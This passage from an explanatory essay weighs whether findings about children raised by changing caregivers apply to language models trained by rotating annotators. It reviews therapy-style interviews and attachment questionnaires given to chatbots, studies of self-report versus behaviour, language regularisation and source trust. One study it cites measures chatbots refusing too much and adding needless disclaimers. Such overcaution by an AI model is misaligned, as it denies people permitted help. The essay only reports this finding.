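To find out what the stories depended on, Khadangi and colleagues ran 525 further sessions with five versions of the three chatbots. They checked the open answers for eleven themes, including shame, fear of replacement, constant self-monitoring, training and limits, without showing the coders which instructions the model had received. Four of their controls bear on whether the conversation itself produced the themes:

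- **Memory.** In half of 200 sessions, the researchers put every question in a new chat, so the model couldn't build on its earlier answers. These sessions contained 96% as many themes as the continuous ones.
- **Correction.** Halfway through some sessions, the therapist announced that the client felt no shame and did not regard evaluation as punishment. The themes did not detectably decrease.
- **Vocabulary.** A ban on words such as "training" and "developers" cut explicit references to training from 17.1% to 1.1% of answers. Shame appeared about as often as before, in 44.0% of answers compared with 42.3%.
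- **Setting.** In place of therapy, some models had a performance review, like an employee's. The themes were at least as common there.

Khadangi and colleagues accept that models have read therapy blogs, trauma memoirs and clinical questionnaires, but they argue that role-play alone can't explain why the same few themes return after all these changes. They conclude that the models have a stable tendency to describe themselves in terms of training, evaluation and constraint, but they don't claim that the models suffer.

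The controls support a stable tendency. The themes appeared in the first answer of a new chat, so they don't require a long conversation. But the memory control removed only the earlier answers. Each new chat repeated the instructions that gave the model its role, which was a therapy client in half of these sessions and someone telling their life story to an interviewer or editor in the other half. The correction named shame and punishment, which may have prompted the model to mention them again, as Khadangi and colleagues acknowledge. The performance review also invited answers about evaluation, because it asked what failures the model worried about and how it handled pressure.

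How they counted themes matters even more. A plain statement that a model learned from a large body of text and can't verify everything would count towards both the training and limits themes, although it is true and expresses no distress. So the total can stay high even when the story of an unhappy childhood is gone from the answers.

Another experiment shows this. Khadangi and colleagues asked models nearly the same questions in 100 sessions but varied the interviewer's stance. At the end, each model took the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety questionnaire with each answer scored from 0 to 3. In people, a total of 10 or more counts as moderate or severe anxiety.

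| Interviewer's stance | Average anxiety score, out of 21 | Sessions in the moderate or severe range | Emotional themes per answer | Technical themes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% | 1.78 | 1.99 |
| Cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 96% | 2.39 | 2.07 |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% | 0.40 | 2.54 |
| Declining to treat the model as having feelings | 0 | 0% | 0.27 | 2.74 |

Without the therapist's warmth or the cognitive therapy exercises, technical themes became slightly more common and most emotional ones disappeared. The image of scar tissue, among Gemini's most striking themes in the first interviews, appeared in only about 0.1% of answers in the controlled sessions, though these used a different version of Gemini.

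The instructions largely explain the anxiety scores. In the cognitive therapy condition, the interviewer responded to each of 13 answers by asking the model to find something in it that sounded like a "global negative belief", so the model had produced 13 such beliefs before it received the questionnaire. In the last condition, the interviewer invited the model to say so if it would be misleading to present itself as having feelings, and to describe its design instead. One model in that condition refused to answer the questionnaire, and the other 24 sessions all scored 0.

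The models identified the questionnaire by name in all 100 sessions, so it was not a disguised test. Its questions were about how often various worries had bothered them over the last two weeks, but each session was a new conversation with the chatbot's memory turned off, so the models had no previous two weeks to report on.

A person with an anxiety disorder may well tell a kind therapist more than a brusque one, but it would be very odd for a group of patients to average 13 with one interviewer and 0 with another. If they did, nobody would use the higher score to infer how the patients' parents had treated them. Hryszko's trusting opening likewise changed Gemini's behavior without changing its training.

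Even the way the researchers presented a questionnaire could change the result. In the first interviews, one version of ChatGPT scored 12 on the GAD-7 when they gave it one question at a time and 0 when they gave it all seven at once.

### An attachment questionnaire for 32 models

The therapy study's questions were about anxiety in general, while *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (Zhou, Guan and Zhang, 2026) used the Experiences in Close Relationships-Revised scale, a questionnaire about adult attachment. Half of its 36 statements concern anxiety, such as fear of rejection, and half concern avoidance, meaning discomfort with closeness. Each of 32 models completed the questionnaire ten times, rating every statement from 1 to 7.

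Zhou and colleagues count an average score above 4 on anxiety or avoidance as high. A model that is low on both is "secure", and one with high anxiety but low avoidance is "preoccupied", the adult counterpart of a clingy child. Twenty-six models were secure, six (including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) were preoccupied, and none scored high on avoidance.

Some models in the secure and preoccupied groups have similar anxiety scores. GPT-5.1 is classified as secure with a score of 3.8, and GPT-4o as preoccupied with 4.1. GPT-5.2 and one of ByteDance's Doubao models count as secure because their scores averaged 4.0, but both were classified as preoccupied in most of their ten runs. Classifying models by their most frequent result would give 24 secure and eight preoccupied.

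Repeated runs usually gave much the same scores, but this does not by itself show that the questionnaire measures something lasting. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for 24 of the 32 models, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. At that setting, a model will tend to give the same answer to the same question whether or not the answer reflects anything about its past.

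The instructions also told every model never to mention "being an AI or lacking emotions", which ruled out the most natural answer, and to imagine a romantic relationship if it had no experience of one. Zhou and colleagues added the instruction to prevent refusals. This may be why the Claude models in the study, which all scored as secure, answered a kind of questionnaire that Claude had declined in the therapy study. The scores therefore describe how a model writes about an imaginary partner, and none of the questionnaire's statements were about annotators or developers.

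A short description of a personality moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores across most of the scale, even though the model had the same weights, and therefore the same upbringing, each time. Its anxiety score was 4.7 without a description. When the instructions described someone who values independence and plays down close relationships, its anxiety fell to 1.8 and its avoidance rose from 2.4 to 6.3. When they described someone who depends on other people's acceptance, its anxiety rose to 6.9.

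*Machine Love* (2023) reports an experiment in which a model filled in an attachment questionnaire while imitating people with different attachment styles. Its scores matched those typical of each style. A model can evidently give an anxious person's answers because it has learned how anxious people answer, even without an anxious history of its own.

Zhou and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence that models have human emotions, stable psychological traits or clinically meaningful attachment styles.

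Training probably affects the unprompted scores, but not in the way that upbringing affects a child's. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) argues that training pressures organise how models describe themselves, but it limits this claim to self-descriptions. If annotators prefer warm and attentive replies, preference training would teach a model to write like someone comfortable with closeness. The low avoidance in all 32 models would then reflect what the annotators rewarded rather than how long they stayed.

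The same reasoning applies to Claude's refusal. A developer can train a model to say it has no feelings or to explore whether it does, and either answer could come from a steady group of annotators or a changing one.

### Whether the answers predict behaviour

Self-descriptions would be more useful if they at least matched what models do. Human questionnaires might not suit machines, so Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote one about chatbots' habits, such as refusing too much and adding unnecessary disclaimers. He gave its 300 items to 25 models 30 times each, and 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary writing.

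The questionnaire gave consistent results, but the average correlation between the models' answers and the human ratings was only 0.09. The correlation for wordiness was higher, at 0.40. A model's answers can therefore carry some information about its habits, at least those as easy to see as wordiness.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) also found that the traits models reported matched their behaviour on tasks at close to chance level in small and medium-sized models, and only occasionally in the leading ones. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned each questionnaire statement into a matching practical situation. This should have made behaviour easier to predict, but across 25 models the questionnaire answers still predicted it poorly.

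*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) is a little more favourable to self-reports. On detailed questionnaires, models' answers matched their behaviour about as well as people's do, as long as both came from the same conversation. For most models, the agreement collapsed when they came from separate conversations. Giving a model a fixed personality made its answers steadier but did not make its behaviour match them.

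Zhou and colleagues had pairs of models act as friends or couples, and judged the conversations on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a preoccupied attachment style, scored 4.04 overall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a secure one, scored 4.03. They then instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek V4 Pro to be fearful, meaning high in both anxiety and avoidance. The two models' questionnaire scores became nearly identical, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's conversations scored 4.03 and DeepSeek's only 2.83.

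Some of a model's self-descriptions may still reflect its training accurately. But given this evidence, researchers need behavioural tests, such as tests for a preference under stress or a response to separation, before they treat a questionnaire score as a sign of attachment.

### Testing for an effect of turnover

Neither the therapy study nor the attachment study compared a model's answers with a record of who its annotators were or how long they stayed. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini come from companies with different workforces, yet their answers had a very similar balance of themes. Drawing on the same kinds of text could explain this, but so could the companies' similar training methods.

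Khadangi and colleagues suggest comparing copies of one model saved after pretraining, after fine-tuning on examples, after preference training and after safety training. If the pretrained copy already continued a therapy transcript with a story of strict parents and a chaotic childhood, the story would have come from the pretraining data. If the story appeared only after preference training, something in that stage must have encouraged it. But the comparison would not show whether annotator turnover mattered, because every copy would share the same annotators.

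To test the effect of turnover, a developer would have to train models that differ only in who gave the feedback. It could start with one pretrained model and collect two sets of judgments on the same 50,000 pairs of outputs, using the same written instructions. Forty annotators who stay for the whole project would produce one set, and groups of forty who are replaced every week would produce the other. The developer would then train several models on each set, because chance alone can make two runs differ, and interview all of them under each of the four stances.

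Ordinary preference training data doesn't include who made each judgment, so turnover could affect these models only by changing the choices annotators make. To help show how, the developer could create a third set of judgments by taking the steady group's choices and reversing some at random until they were as inconsistent as those of the rotating groups. If models trained on this set produced the same unhappy stories as models trained on the rotating groups' choices, inconsistency alone would be enough to explain the stories.

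A cheaper test would be to interview a model whose later training used only grader models and automatic checks. If its answers also included complaints about strict human parents, those complaints could not be a record of how annotators had treated it.

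## Which findings about children carry over

Without an experiment that changes only the people who give feedback, the best way to judge whether a finding about children applies to models is by its cause. By that standard, a finding carries over only if the mechanism that produces it in children also exists in the model. Similarly, penicillin cures some sore throats by killing bacteria, so it won't help someone whose throat is sore from shouting.

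Whether a finding about children carries over to AI depends largely on how one describes the mechanism behind it. "Learning from other people" is so broad that every finding would carry over, while a description in terms of hormones would exclude every machine. A reasonable description includes the features without which the finding would disappear. A description of attachment should therefore include recognising people, because a child who couldn't tell her father from a stranger wouldn't miss him in particular. It should leave out having arms, because a child without them could still become attached.

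A mechanism can also exist in a model but be too weak to matter, so each verdict in the table comes with a test that could overturn it. Several of these tests use annotator codes, which researchers would have to add to the training data.

| Finding | Mechanism in children | Does model training have it? | Verdict | Test that could overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a known caregiver harms a child | A bond with that person | No | Doesn't carry over | Change the annotator codes but none of the judgments, and look for lasting harm |
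| One caregiver who stays protects a child | The same bond | No | Doesn't carry over | Keep one code throughout while the others change, and look for a benefit |
| Children recover better if they are placed earlier | Early bonds, or less accumulated neglect | Not the bonds; possibly the accumulation | Only the second part might carry over | Correct models after short and long periods of bad training, and compare their recovery |
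| Some institutionalised children are friendly to all strangers | Probably too little chance to rely on one person | No | Doesn't carry over | See whether models trained with steady codes are more reserved with new users |
| New staff often give poorer care | Inexperience | Yes | Carries over | Have new and experienced annotators judge the same outputs |
| Unpredictable care goes with weaker memory | Unknown, perhaps stress | Unknown | Undecided | Present the same judgments in a regular and an irregular order |
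| Children make inconsistent language regular | Probably limited memory for rare forms | In small models, but doubtful in large ones | May carry over | Train models of several sizes on the same inconsistent text |
| Preschoolers trust people who have been accurate | A record of each person's accuracy | Only if the data identify the source | Carries over on that condition | Train a model with codes, and see whether it learns equally from good and bad annotators |

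### Findings that rest on attachment

Losing a known caregiver harms a child because she had a bond with that person. Ordinary preference training doesn't distinguish between annotators, so a model has no bond with any one of them that rotation could break.

An annotator's departure can still affect a model, because her replacement may make different judgments. Turnover in the Russian orphanages did some of its harm in a similar way, when untrained staff replaced trained staff. That part of the finding doesn't depend on a bond. A new annotator may misread the instructions or miss an error that her predecessor would have caught, and a company can measure this from the judgments without training a model.

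The benefit to a child of one person who stays also depends on a bond with that person. A constitution can usefully keep the standard of judgment steady while annotators and even developer teams change, but this does not make it the equivalent of a steady parent. A kibbutz infant could also go to its mother for comfort, whereas no part of training gives a model a reason to seek out its constitution under stress.

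It is less clear whether the finding about age at placement carries over, because researchers don't know why the Bucharest children who moved earlier did better on some measures. They may have been young enough to form good early bonds, or they may have suffered less neglect. Only the second explanation could apply to models, if long training on bad judgments is harder to correct than short training.

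Developers can also return a model to an earlier state, whereas foster parents cannot return a child of 30 months to the state she was in at six months. Suppose a company finds in June that the annotators it hired in March were rewarding flattery. If it saved a copy of the model's weights in February, it can restore that copy and continue training without the bad judgments. Those judgments have no effect on the restored model, however long they went on.

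Restoring the copy also removes everything useful the model learned after February, and it works only if someone notices the problem. A company that wants to keep the later training has to correct the model as it is. It then can't be sure which earlier effects will survive, since some did and others didn't in the experiments on conflicting training.

The harm from unpredictable care may not depend on attachment, so the lack of a bond doesn't settle whether this finding carries over. In the animal experiments, the harm may come partly through stress, which has no agreed counterpart in a training run. Developers also deliberately shuffle the judgments, making their order as unpredictable as the overall mix allows, because this usually helps training. That is a reason to doubt that unpredictable order harms models as it may harm children.

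### Friendliness to everyone

A chatbot is equally warm to everyone who opens a new chat, much as some children from institutions will walk off with a stranger. Many people helped shape both, but these similarities don't show that a lack of steady caregivers made the chatbot this way.

A plausible explanation for the children's overfriendliness is that no particular adult was reliably there for them, so they had little reason to treat one adult differently from another. Foster care reduced the overfriendliness somewhat, which fits this explanation. The chatbot's warmth most likely comes from the content of its training. Annotators and written rules favour friendly answers, and training makes such answers more likely for every user. At the start of a new chat without saved notes, the model also has almost no information to tell users apart.

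The two explanations lead to different predictions. A chatbot would still be warm to strangers if one annotator who liked warm answers made every judgment for ten years, and it would be reserved if the judgments came from a thousand annotators who each stayed for a day and preferred reserved answers. A rule that staff should reward shyness might change how an institutionalised child behaves at the door, but it wouldn't give her anyone to rely on.

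A shop assistant is a better comparison. She greets every customer warmly because that is her job, so her warmth isn't evidence that she grew up in an orphanage.

### How children regularise inconsistent language

In *When learners surpass their models*, Singleton and Newport (2004) studied a deaf boy they call Simon as he learned American Sign Language. His parents were his only source of the language. Both had learned it in their late teens and often made mistakes, such as sometimes leaving out a required part of a sign.

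Simon's own signing was much more consistent. *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation* (Hudson Kam and Newport, 2005) reports that his signing was in most respects indistinguishable from that of children whose parents were native signers. He seems to have picked out the forms his parents used most often and used them nearly all the time. Psychologists call this regularisation.

Regularisation didn't always lead Simon to correct signing. For vehicles, his parents usually used a handshape that is not typical of American Sign Language, and he used it consistently. This is good evidence that he wasn't learning from someone else. It also shows that regularisation can remove scattered errors but makes a common error permanent.

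Hudson Kam and Newport tested the same tendency in the laboratory with an invented language called Sillyspeak. It had four verbs, twelve nouns and a determiner (a small word like "the"), which came after the noun. Over six sessions of 10 to 20 minutes, an experimenter acted out scenes with toys and described them in Sillyspeak. In a seventh session, she showed each learner new scenes, gave the first word of each description and asked the learner to finish it.

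*Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2009) compared children aged five to seven with adults. Some learners heard the main determiner after every noun. Others heard it after a random 60% of nouns, and after the rest they heard either no determiner or a rarer one from a set of two or four. The table covers only the learners who heard inconsistent language, and counts a learner as consistent if at most one of their answers broke the pattern.

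| What the learner did | Children (22) | Adults (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the main determiner every time | 8 | 0 |
| Never used a determiner | 8 | 2 |
| Followed another consistent pattern | 3 | 0 |
| Varied, as the speaker had | 3 | 10 |

Nineteen of the 22 children were consistent, compared with two of the 12 adults. One child had settled on a rare determiner. Another used a blend of the two rare ones, and only in sentences with an object. These individual patterns weren't visible in the average use of the main determiner, because children who always used it balanced out children who never did.

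The eight children who dropped the determiner may have been following the majority pattern in what they heard after all, because the experimenter had taught the nouns without determiners. In the 2005 paper, Hudson Kam and Newport calculate that, including these vocabulary lessons, learners in the 60% group heard a determiner after only 35% of nouns. Two of the eight children who heard consistent sentences also never used the determiner. The counts for the two simplest conditions are identical in the 2005 and 2009 papers, so 15 of the children probably appear in both, and the second paper is only partly a new test.

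Hudson Kam and Newport suspect that children regularise because they have trouble storing or retrieving rare forms. Adults did something similar when the task was hard enough. In a separate experiment with a larger language, adults heard the main determiner 60% of the time and 16 rare ones 2.5% of the time each, but used the main one in almost 90% of their answers. When the rare forms were just as rare but each went with particular nouns, adults learned them all fairly accurately. So adults struggled because the forms were numerous and unpredictable, not just because they were rare.

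Chen and Schuler (2022) point out that children don't regularise everything. English-speaking children learn that people say "walking" in some settings and "walkin'" in others, because the choice depends on something they can notice. The speaker's identity can also be a clue. *Acquiring Variation in an Artificial Language* (Samara, 2017) uses an invented language in which different speakers favour different forms. Ordinary preference data leave out the equivalent clue, which is the annotator's identity.

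### Whether models regularise too

Pretraining encourages a model to copy inconsistency, as the adults did. Suppose a determiner follows 60% of the nouns in a text, at random, and the model gives it a probability of q. The model's average loss is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when q is 0.6. A model that regularised and set q to 0.99 would have a loss of about 1.85, so training would push q back towards 0.6.

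Preference training can have the opposite effect. Take the earlier case in which 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, which puts A's score about 0.41 above B's. Say an earlier version of the model wrote each answer half the time, and these are the only two answers it can give. Reinforcement learning then looks for the best balance between a high score and the penalty for drifting from that version. If the penalty has weight λ, the best share for A is

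σ(0.41 / λ)

The model would give answer A 60% of the time with λ at 1, matching the annotators, and about 98% of the time with λ at 0.1. Real training may stop before reaching this balance, but a weak penalty can turn a modest majority among annotators into a nearly uniform answer from the model.

This resembles what Simon did with his parents' handshape, but it has a different cause. The model favours answer A because A scores higher, and it doesn't have to forget answer B to do so. The difference should be visible in behaviour, since some children settled on a rare form or invented their own pattern, whereas training for a higher score would not favour the lower-scoring answer here. Developers therefore can't use studies of children to predict how strongly preference training will regularise.

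Experiments with models give mixed results. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, adapted an experiment in which learners encountered nine invented nouns, some with plurals ending in "-ka" and the rest with irregular endings. The models read short passages with these nouns, then filled in plurals for six new nouns. Ma and Xu tested GPT-4o and o3-mini, two older OpenAI models, and compared them with the children and adults from the original experiment.

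| Learner | Use of "-ka" after five regular nouns and four exceptions | Use of "-ka" after three regular nouns and six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plurals with "-ka" in the material | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| Adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

Ma and Xu conclude that o3-mini matches frequencies as adults do. Its averages fit this well, but individual runs tended to use "-ka" either nearly always or hardly ever. That is consistent behavior, so averages may be as misleading here as they were for Sillyspeak. The models' weights didn't change, so the study tests how a finished model uses its prompt and provides only indirect evidence about training.

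The sharp change in the children's results fits the linguist Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle, under which a child can learn a rule for N items if there are no more than N / ln N exceptions. For nine nouns the limit is about 4.1, so children should be able to learn the rule with four exceptions but not with six. Results from 14-month-old infants also fit the principle. For 16 sentences the predicted limit is 5.8, and the infants learned a word-order rule when five of the 16 broke it, but not when six did.

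In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) looked for the same limit in BabyBERTa, a small language model, and this time training did change the weights. They trained many copies from scratch on sentences of invented words, with different proportions of exceptions. They then tested whether each copy gave a higher probability to a new sentence that followed the rule than to one with a word order absent from its training data. Accuracy fell gradually as exceptions increased, and none of the six tests showed a significant drop at the predicted limit. The copies also needed far more material than the infants did. With ten passes through the data, they learned nothing from 1,000 sentences but learned something from 2,000.

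If preference training behaves in the same way, each inconsistent judgment would slightly weaken the rule a model learns, however few there are. This is a guess, because BabyBERTa learned by predicting missing words, without any rewards.

The memory explanation has some support in small networks. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that networks with less capacity develop more regular languages. But neither limited capacity nor inconsistent input always makes a language more regular. In *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability on Neural-Agent Iterated Language* (2021), networks learned a language from each other over several generations, with each grammatical marker missing 10% of the time. The researchers expected the networks either to drop the markers or to use them more consistently, but the language became unintelligible before either happened.

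Large models can store vast numbers of rare forms, so a child's memory limits may have little relevance to them. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) nevertheless predicts that models trained on other models' text will lose rare forms and become more regular. It attributes this partly to models getting more practice with frequent words during training. If so, large models would regularise even with ample memory, and the finding about children would again be a poor guide to how much they regularise.

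### Whom children believe

A child with several caregivers also has to decide whom to believe when they disagree. Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, tested this by having two people name objects, one correctly and one incorrectly. The two then gave conflicting names for an object the child had never seen.

Koenig and Harris tested 119 children. Four-year-olds asked the more accurate of two people for the names of things and believed her answers. They could also predict which of the two would be right in future. Three-year-olds showed no such preference, but they did prefer someone who knew the names to someone who admitted not knowing. In a third experiment, the children extended their trust to nonverbal information.

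The three-year-olds may have needed an easier task. *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009) describes a later version by Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in which the two people kept the same seats, the experimenter repeated what each had said, and there were four objects to name instead of three. With these changes, even three-year-olds could keep track of who was accurate. In another study, Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that three-year-olds still preferred the accurate person up to a week later, so they must have linked the record of accuracy to a particular person and remembered it.

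Children also trust some people before seeing any evidence of their accuracy. In an experiment that Corriveau and colleagues cite in the *British Journal of Developmental Psychology*, three- and four-year-olds at first believed an adult over another child, but switched if the adult made mistakes and the child didn't. Children aged three to five also trusted a familiar preschool teacher more than an unfamiliar one. This finding could carry over to models if the extra trust comes from a year of hearing the teacher name things correctly, but not if it comes from a bond with her, in which case it belongs with the attachment findings.

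Luchkina, Corriveau and Sobel (2020), in *I Don't Believe What You Said Before*, found that preschoolers also discount what they have already learned from someone who later turns out to be inaccurate. Doing this requires them to remember who told them what.

### Whom models believe

Finished models can use a record of accuracy when they are given one. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a log of river forecasts by two men in a fictional village. Over 20 weeks, one was right 18 times and the other 10 times. The models chose to consult the better forecaster in 96–100% of trials. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated a new forecast 15.5 to 41.1 points more likely when it came from him than when it came from the other man.

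Children who trust someone on one subject don't necessarily trust them on others, and the models showed the same pattern. Five of the six also believed the better forecaster more about hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever. His record made almost no difference when he blamed spirits. But Guan put the log in every prompt, so the models never had to remember who had been right, whereas the three-year-olds had to remember for a week.

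Without such a log, models do much worse. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models change their answers more when a claim comes from a more reliable source, and they performed close to chance. A source's popularity affected their answers slightly more than its reliability did (correlations of 0.07 and 0.03). Larger, newer models were no better at using reliability.

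This may be partly due to pretraining. *The SMeL Test* (2025) notes that models learn from documents that aren't labelled by source, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by style. Later training can change which kinds of source a model relies on. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026), later training made Qwen3 models rely modestly more on documents and less on users' claims. But that preference is based on the type of source rather than on any individual's record.

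The comparison with annotators depends mainly on whether training itself can give more weight to a reliable source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that it can. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on statements identifying the person behind each alias. Every statement began with one of two random tags, the first marking statements that agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data and the second marking statements that contradicted them.

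The researchers then trained the model on new statements about new aliases, with no questions to show which were true. The model absorbed more from statements with the reliable tag. After training on a statement with that tag that "xyz" was Cleopatra, for example, it was more likely to answer that xyz had been a queen.

The difference was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights. On questions that asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a completely new tag than with the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure why. Their experiments used statements of fact, so it is unclear whether the effect would occur with preferences.

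Still, this is the closest match between a finding about children and a process in training. The match depends on the tags, because without them the model could not have distinguished the good source's new statements from the bad source's. Ordinary preference data have no such tags to identify the annotator.

### What developers could do

Recording who made each judgment is probably the most useful step, and it should cost little if the company already uses codes to pay its annotators. The record lets developers check whether annotators contradict themselves or each other. If an annotator turns out to have been careless, developers can remove her judgments, restore an earlier copy of the model and retrain it. This does more thoroughly what the preschoolers did when they discounted an inaccurate speaker. Without the record, developers would have to discard the whole batch or keep her mistakes.

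They could also include the codes in the training data, so that a model or reward model might learn more from reliable annotators. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes adding web addresses to documents, which helped models learn from less data. Tests with scrambled addresses showed that the benefit came mainly from grouping documents by source. A random code for each annotator could group their work in the same way without revealing their name. The researchers left the addresses out of the last 10% of training so that the finished model would work without them. Developers would need a similar step, because messages from a chatbot's users don't include annotator codes.

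A model that can recognise annotators might learn to please each of them separately, so developers should first try the codes in a small reward model and test it on annotators who weren't in its training data.

Keeping instructions stable matters too, because changing them can create disagreement even if every annotator stays. Suppose a company asks for short answers until June and thorough ones afterwards, then trains on all the judgments together. If 55% of the pooled judgments favour short answers, a penalty weight of 0.1 in the earlier formula would make the model choose the short answer about 88% of the time, even though nobody at the company decided it should.

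Instructions can be stable and still be bad, as Simon's handshape for vehicles shows. When developers have a reason to change the instructions, they should do so, store the version number with each judgment and have annotators redo a sample of the old comparisons. The developers can then discard the outdated judgments or train on them separately.

The case for keeping the same annotators is weaker than research on children might suggest, because it depends on their skill rather than a bond. Before a group leaves, a company could have the newcomers judge several hundred of the same comparisons without seeing the earlier answers. If the newcomers do as well, the model loses little when the group leaves. If they do worse, a few weeks of overlap or better training might fix the problem. Annotators have good reasons to want secure jobs, whether or not that affects the model.
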